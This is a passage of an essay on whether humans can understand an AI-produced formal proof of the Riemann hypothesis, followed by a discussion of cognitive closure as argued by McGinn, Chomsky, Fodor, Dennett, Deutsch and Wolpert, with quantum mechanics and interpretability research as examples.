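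Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that people should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. Under this rule, Alpöge would have had to wait to publish. But Rubinstein and Sernau could start work only because he published the files, and the same was true of the people who explained the Jacobian counterexample. Calling the proof incomplete is reasonable as a description of the work that remains, but a ban on publishing would delay that work.

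Other mathematicians are already trying to give such talks. On December 1, hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Whether it counts as a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, the philosophers who distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones, go further than Tao. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people have to be able to grasp a proof and share it with one another. They think a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since a mathematician can, in principle, check the whole argument alone.

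They also point out that ordinary proofs leave gaps, rely on unstated assumptions and often contain small mistakes. The usual explanation of why such proofs are convincing is that someone could, in principle, expand them into complete formal proofs. With the Riemann hypothesis, people have the formal proof but lack the understanding that normally comes first.

The argument about trust is weaker than it looks. Anyone with enough computing power can download the files and run several checkers, so they do not have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the result, though they do have to trust the software and the computer. A mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups has to trust many people whose work they have not read, and few would say that the classification therefore lacks a proof.

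De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that a proof should convey ideas, since nobody can yet take an idea from the Lean files and use it with confidence on another problem.

### Proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime

Gamburd accepts that machines have long helped with proofs, and imagines a staircase that rises from proofs a person can see as a whole to certificates that no one has read. The four-colour theorem is on a lower step, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is higher up. Above it, Gamburd places proofs that nobody could get through in a lifetime, because they cover too many cases or their parts depend on one another in too many ways.

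Gamburd expected such proofs before long, because developers train AI systems on the proof checker's result, which doesn't depend on whether a proof is readable. By the arithmetic above, Alpöge's original files already belonged on that step, but the compact edition that followed five days later did not. So the first version of a machine's proof is a poor guide to whether people can read the argument in any form. Developers can also train models to write more readable solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues did with school maths problems, though the model then solved fewer of them.

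Length is the easier of Gamburd's two reasons to address, since machines can shorten text. If the difficulty comes from the connections between the parts, a shorter version might be just as hard to understand. Nobody has measured how interconnected the Riemann proof is. One could start by counting how many earlier results each major lemma needs and checking whether people can divide the proof into parts with only a few connections to the rest.

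The number theorist Peter Sarnak described a test, which he named after AlphaZero, in which a machine would receive only the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to work out whether it is true. The 1916 conjecture limits the size of the numbers in a certain sequence, and Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974 using a large amount of modern theory. Sarnak predicts that a machine would fail, because such theorems depend on theories that people built up over generations. He worries about what would happen if he is wrong. Gamburd quotes him as saying that mathematicians would then know that important statements are true without understanding why.

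The Riemann proof does not test Sarnak's prediction, because Claude had learned from the mathematical literature and the proof relies heavily on existing theories. But the outcome Sarnak feared has happened anyway, at least for now.

The proof draws on human theories, which improves the prospects of understanding it. Specialists already know what a theta lift is, so they can start with the unfamiliar ways the proof combines such ideas. A machine that passed Sarnak's test might have invented its own concepts, which people would have to learn first.

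### How quickly people might understand it

Alpöge expects the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that distilling its ideas will take years. Both could be right, since they may mean different things. The compact edition appeared within a week, and producing it did not require anyone to understand the proof. Turning the proof into ideas that number theorists can use is much slower, because people have to learn each part and compare it with what they already know.

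People may also lose interest. Five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil that problem as a source of further advances. The problem matters more for the methods people develop while trying to solve it than for its direct applications. Once someone has the answer, there is less reason to spend years looking for a good method. The same could happen in number theory, although the prestige of the Riemann hypothesis should attract plenty of readers to the proof.

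Timothy Gowers has suggested that the best machine proofs can be recognised by their methods, which should be new and surprising but come to seem natural once people have seen them. Nobody can apply this test to the Riemann proof until the 13 hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide have readable proofs. It would be a stronger sign of understanding if a number theorist used chains of theta lifts to prove something that Claude had not already proved.

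## The mind–body problem and quantum mechanics: are some truths closed to the human mind?

The Riemann proof builds on concepts that specialists already have. Nobody could understand a proof that relied on a concept no human could form. Some philosophers think certain truths are beyond human understanding for this reason, even if they are short and simple.

The usual definition of cognitive closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot. A property that a mind cannot grasp may still be real and quite ordinary.

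McGinn's *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) illustrates this with imaginary beings who can think about gaps between objects but not about gaps inside them. They see that objects can be split and squeezed, and they wonder how this is possible. If the answer is that objects consist of tiny parts with spaces in between, they can never understand it, and they may decide that splitting a log is a miracle.

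They could still learn a lot about it. Suppose gaps make up 40 percent of a material, so that no pressure can squeeze it below 60 percent of its original volume. The beings could measure this limit, assign the material the number 0.4 and correctly predict how far it will shrink, without any idea what the number measures.

### Why consciousness might be out of reach

The mind–body problem is the problem of explaining how conscious experience depends on the brain. Activity in the brain causes pain and the experience of seeing yellow, but nobody can explain why this activity should feel like anything. McGinn argues that an explanation exists and that people can never grasp it:

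1. Consciousness depends on the brain, and nature contains no miracles. Some natural property of the brain must therefore explain consciousness. Call this property P.
2. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience does not reveal P. People in pain can describe the pain, but they can't tell by attending to it how it depends on nerve cells.
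4. Looking at the brain does not reveal P either. The senses present things in space, with shapes, positions and movements, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain experience.
5. Scientists also infer things they cannot see, but they introduce only what they need to explain their observations. Everything they observe in the brain has a physical explanation that leaves out consciousness, so this kind of inference never leads to P.
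6. People have no other way to form the concept, so P is closed to them.

A separate argument concerns bats, which navigate by echoes. A complete theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience. Understanding that theory would require grasping what the experience is like, and McGinn thinks people can't do so because they have never had a similar experience.

P may nevertheless be simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, and McGinn thinks it is probably less complicated than language, which people understand better. People with much larger brains would still fail to understand P if they formed their concepts in the same way. Closure therefore differs from a shortage of working memory or reading time.

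Step 5 is the weakest. It covers only the study of the brain, but researchers can also record people's brain activity while asking them what they are feeling. They can then look for the theory that best explains why the two go together, and that theory might need concepts that a purely physical explanation would not. McGinn could answer that people have nothing from which to build those concepts, but that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

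The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of a book by McGinn, objects that McGinn never checked whether scientists already had the missing concepts. McGinn had said these would have to describe a level between experience and the physical brain. Dennett thinks this is an excellent description of the software level at which cognitive scientists already work. Many philosophers would reply that software can explain what people do and say, but not why any of it feels like something. This disagreement is about what needs explaining, and it could arise even if human minds had no limits.

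### Understanding by taking things apart

In 1993 McGinn proposed a more general conjecture about what people can understand, which he called CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". He proposed that people understand something by finding its basic parts and the laws by which those parts combine and change. For example, we understand "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" from the same three words and the rules for ordering them. We understand physics and geometry in a similar way. McGinn suggests that consciousness, free will and several other philosophical puzzles do not fit this pattern, which is why people make so little progress with them.

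He admits that he has nothing like a worked-out theory of human reason to support this. He also distinguishes closure from bias, in which a mind is badly suited to a subject but may still master it by some other route.

An experiment on language shows how this can happen. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese, and invented rules of a kind that no known language has, such as always putting "no" after the third word. People could learn both, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for grammar, grew with practice only for the real rules. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* describes Moro's experiments as proof that some languages are impossible for the brain. "Impossible" is too strong if people can learn the rules as they would a puzzle.

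Quantum mechanics is a bigger problem for the conjecture. McGinn says in a note that it puzzles people because they cannot interpret it in the CALM way. But people discovered quantum mechanics and use it every day. If he is right about why it is puzzling, CALM describes which theories people find intelligible, not which ones they can discover.

### A theory that people use but cannot picture

In quantum mechanics, physicists calculate the chance of an event from a number called an amplitude. Suppose an electron can reach a point on a screen through either of two slits, and the amplitude for each route is 0.1. The chance is the square of the amplitude, so with one slit open it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With both open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Ordinary probability would add the two chances and give 0.02.

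At another point the amplitudes may be 0.1 and −0.1. They add up to 0, so the electron never arrives there when both slits are open, although it sometimes does when one is closed. In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, which makes them even less like anything in everyday life.

Physicists can use these rules to predict the strength of the electron's magnetism, and the prediction agrees with the measured value to about one part in a trillion. Yet Richard Feynman, who helped develop the theory behind this prediction, said that nobody understood quantum mechanics. Dennett points out that even Feynman did not say nobody ever would.

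Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics as their main example of a theory that people have but do not fully grasp. They argue that physicists' grasp improves with practice. Beginners have to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while experts often know roughly what the answer should be before they calculate it, and sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. Part of this skill comes from analogies with ordinary waves and vectors, familiar from other subjects.

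A different formulation can also help. Physicists can replace amplitudes with Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. The predictions are the same, but the new form suggests other analogies, much as the magic square made Number Scrabble easier to think about.

If understanding an idea means being able to explain it and use it elsewhere, physicists understand a great deal of quantum mechanics, but they do not agree on what an amplitude is. In a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, 36 percent of more than 1,100 researchers favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, which avoids describing what happens between measurements, and 15 percent favoured the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome occurs. Physicists can state and argue about each interpretation, so the disagreement does not look much like the result of a missing concept.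 They seem to have several candidate explanations but no experiment to decide between them, and the right explanation may not be among them.

Gravity once seemed just as baffling. Chomsky (2014) recalls in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that Galileo and his contemporaries considered a theory intelligible only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. The philosopher David Hume concluded that nature's ultimate secrets would always remain obscure.

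Later physicists stopped worrying about this. Chomsky thinks they had lowered their goal from understanding the world to having theories they could understand. Boudry and colleagues find hope in similar cases, such as the once bizarre ideas that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

The later history of gravity favours the optimists. In 1915 Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. Changes in this curvature spread no faster than light, so nothing acts instantly at a distance. This solved Newton's puzzle, although it required an unfamiliar kind of geometry. McGinn himself concedes that the philosopher John Locke seems to have been wrong to think that the true science of matter would always be beyond us.

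### Rats in a prime number maze

Chomsky divides the questions that a species faces into problems, which its mind is equipped to solve, and mysteries, which it is not. He says that no amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because the rat lacks the concept of a prime number. He calls it a truism that we should expect some questions to be mysteries for us, since humans are organisms too.

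Chomsky argues that whatever gives an organism its abilities also limits them. The genes that let people grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings. But people can fly in aeroplanes, and he accepts that instruments sometimes let people match the navigation of ants and bees. People's fixed biology therefore does not determine what they can do with tools.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every finite mind. Boudry and colleagues quote his view that the structure of any such mind restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent.

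Fodor also argued that people learn a concept by guessing what it means and testing the guess. To do this, they must already be able to think of the right guess, so learning can combine the concepts they were born with but never add a new basic one. Dennett finds this absurd, because it implies that Aristotle was born with the concept of an aeroplane but never used it.

Another reply to Fodor is that people can borrow concepts. Someone who could not tell a quark from an electron can still think and talk about quarks, because physicists can tell them apart with instruments. Borrowing extends what people can think about, but they can borrow a concept without understanding it.

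Dogs, rats and monkeys show that a mind can be closed to a truth and never notice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people can understand consciousness. A dog does not know what a prime number is, but it also has no language, no writing and no way of asking, all of which people have. Dennett argues that the monkey isn't baffled by electrons, "not even a little bit", because it can't understand the question either. He therefore asks for an example of a creature that clearly understands a question but could never understand the answer.

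McGinn mentions that children often grasp a problem long before they can grasp its solution, but this limit is usually temporary. He also says that people born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red. Since they can ask what seeing red is like, this is his closest example of people who can understand a question but never its answer. Dennett replies that McGinn assumes, without argument, that such people cannot form the concept.

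If people are in the dog's position, it is more likely to be with questions that have never occurred to them than with the mind–body problem, which they have discussed in detail for centuries.

Boudry and colleagues warn about such predictions. They imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, whose brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, would never understand curved space-time. The prediction would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then.

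### Universal computers and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch completely rejects the analogy in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He thinks that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any being could understand.

Deutsch points out that a universal computer can run any program and, as far as we know, can simulate any physical process, including the workings of a more intelligent mind. People can build such computers, and they can carry out the same steps themselves with pencil and paper. He concludes that other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory, which people can add by using machines. To claim that some truths would still be out of reach, he says, is to claim that part of the world has no explanation, which is like believing in the supernatural.

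But a universal computer can run any program only if it has as much memory and time as the program needs. No brain has this, even with a library of notebooks. By one rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Someone doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of that brain's activity.

A fast computer would remove the delay, but then the computer would be doing the reasoning while the person watched. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering Chinese questions. People outside might think he was fluent, but he would not understand a word. The best-known reply is that the man, the book and the room together form a system that understands Chinese. Even if this is right, it doesn't help Deutsch, because the man still does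 not understand.

Universal computation is also too common to show much about understanding. Even Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of coloured cells, can carry out any computation, but it does not explain anything.

Deutsch could say that people understand an idea by learning it, which is more like installing a program in their own brains, with extra memory if necessary, than simulating another mind from the outside. This is a better argument, but nobody has shown that every idea can be installed this way. The beings who cannot think of gaps inside objects might be able to follow any program on paper and still not have the idea of a gap. It is also debatable whether someone with a greatly enlarged memory wired into their brain would still show what humans can understand.

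In a similar argument online about superintelligence, some people think that the only concepts humans cannot grasp are those too large for working memory, and that writing and computers remove this obstacle. They add that an ant's nervous system might also be a universal computer in theory, but nobody can teach an ant to use it as one. Others reply that some adults never understand decimals, however long they study. If there were a sharp line between universal learners and everyone else, it would have to fall somewhere among humans, and nobody can say where.

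If the ability to learn comes in degrees among people, we need some further reason to believe that no mind could have more of it than the cleverest person. But this objection does not show that any mind can grasp things no human ever could.

### Questions that nobody can ask

David Wolpert, who works on physics and computation at the Santa Fe Institute, asked in a 2022 essay what people can know about things they cannot imagine. He emphasises how limited human language is. Mathematics depends on it, since people write every proof and equation as a finite string of symbols, and he suspects that such strings can express only a small part of reality. A single-celled organism has no concept of a question, let alone of the questions that people ask about it. Understanding some aspects of reality may likewise require a concept as basic as that of a question, but which no human could conceive.

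Dennett makes an argument that could be used against the claim that some truths are closed to the human mind. Chomsky and Fodor both say that people can understand infinitely many sentences, and Dennett asks why these should not include the sentences that express the solutions to our deepest problems. But an infinite collection can leave a lot out, as the even numbers leave out every odd number.

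We can't give an example of a question that no human can conceive, so Wolpert's suggestion is hard to test by looking at human thought. Researchers may have a better chance with AI models, whose internal workings they can inspect. They usually look for concepts that people already have, such as truthfulness or refusal. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose looking for "xeno-representations", which are distinctions that a language model uses but for which people have no adequate concept.

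They support the idea by counting the possible distinctions a model could make, where each distinction picks out a group of states. If one part of a model can be in only ten states, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such groups. With 1,000 states, there are about 10³⁰¹, and people could briefly describe only a tiny fraction of them. But as Pierucci and colleagues say, most of these groups are arbitrary and play no part in what the model does, so the count does not show that any trained model uses a distinction people could not grasp. Language models also learn mainly from human writing, which should push them towards human concepts.

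They therefore describe what a good candidate would look like. Researchers could repeatedly find the same internal pattern in different contexts, and changing it would reliably change what the model did. But attempts to interpret the pattern would keep giving weak or conflicting answers.

A pattern could pass all of these tests because nobody has named the concept yet. English lacks Russian's separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can learn the difference in a minute. A stricter test would show people hundreds of examples, tell them which ones activated the pattern, and ask them to sort new ones. People who succeeded would have acquired the concept, even if they could not put it into words. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, if people kept failing while a small model learned from the same examples, that would be some evidence of a human limit.

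### What would count as evidence

A problem may go unsolved because it is closed to the human mind or because it is very hard. McGinn accepts that a long history of failure suggests, but does not prove, that a problem is closed. The harder the problem would be if people could solve it, the weaker this evidence is.

Suppose you start out thinking the mind–body problem is equally likely to be closed or open. If an open problem like this had a 20 percent chance of being solved every 50 years, then after 200 years of failure the probability that it is closed would be about 71 percent. If the chance were only 5 percent every 50 years, the probability would be about 55 percent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and scientists have had good tools for studying the living brain for only a few decades.

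The record of failed predictions is also less reassuring than it looks. A later discovery can disprove a false claim that people will never understand something, but nothing ever happens to prove such a claim true. The known cases would therefore all be mistakes, even if some of today's pessimists were correct.

A tested theory of how people form concepts would give better evidence for closure, because researchers could use it to predict which concepts are out of reach. McGinn says his view ideally needs such a theory. Boudry and colleagues object that to show that people cannot understand consciousness, McGinn has to know something about consciousness, the human mind and why the two do not match. The more he can say about the mismatch, the less closed the subject seems.

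Having the answer in some form would also help. If scientists had equations that correctly predicted from anyone's brain state what that person would report feeling, including feelings nobody had reported before, people would be like the beings who know the number 0.4 but not what it measures. If students who grew up with the equations found them natural and could explain why they worked, the problem would never have been closed. If generations of specialists could still only calculate with them, the case for closure would be much stronger, though someone might yet find a better way to teach them.
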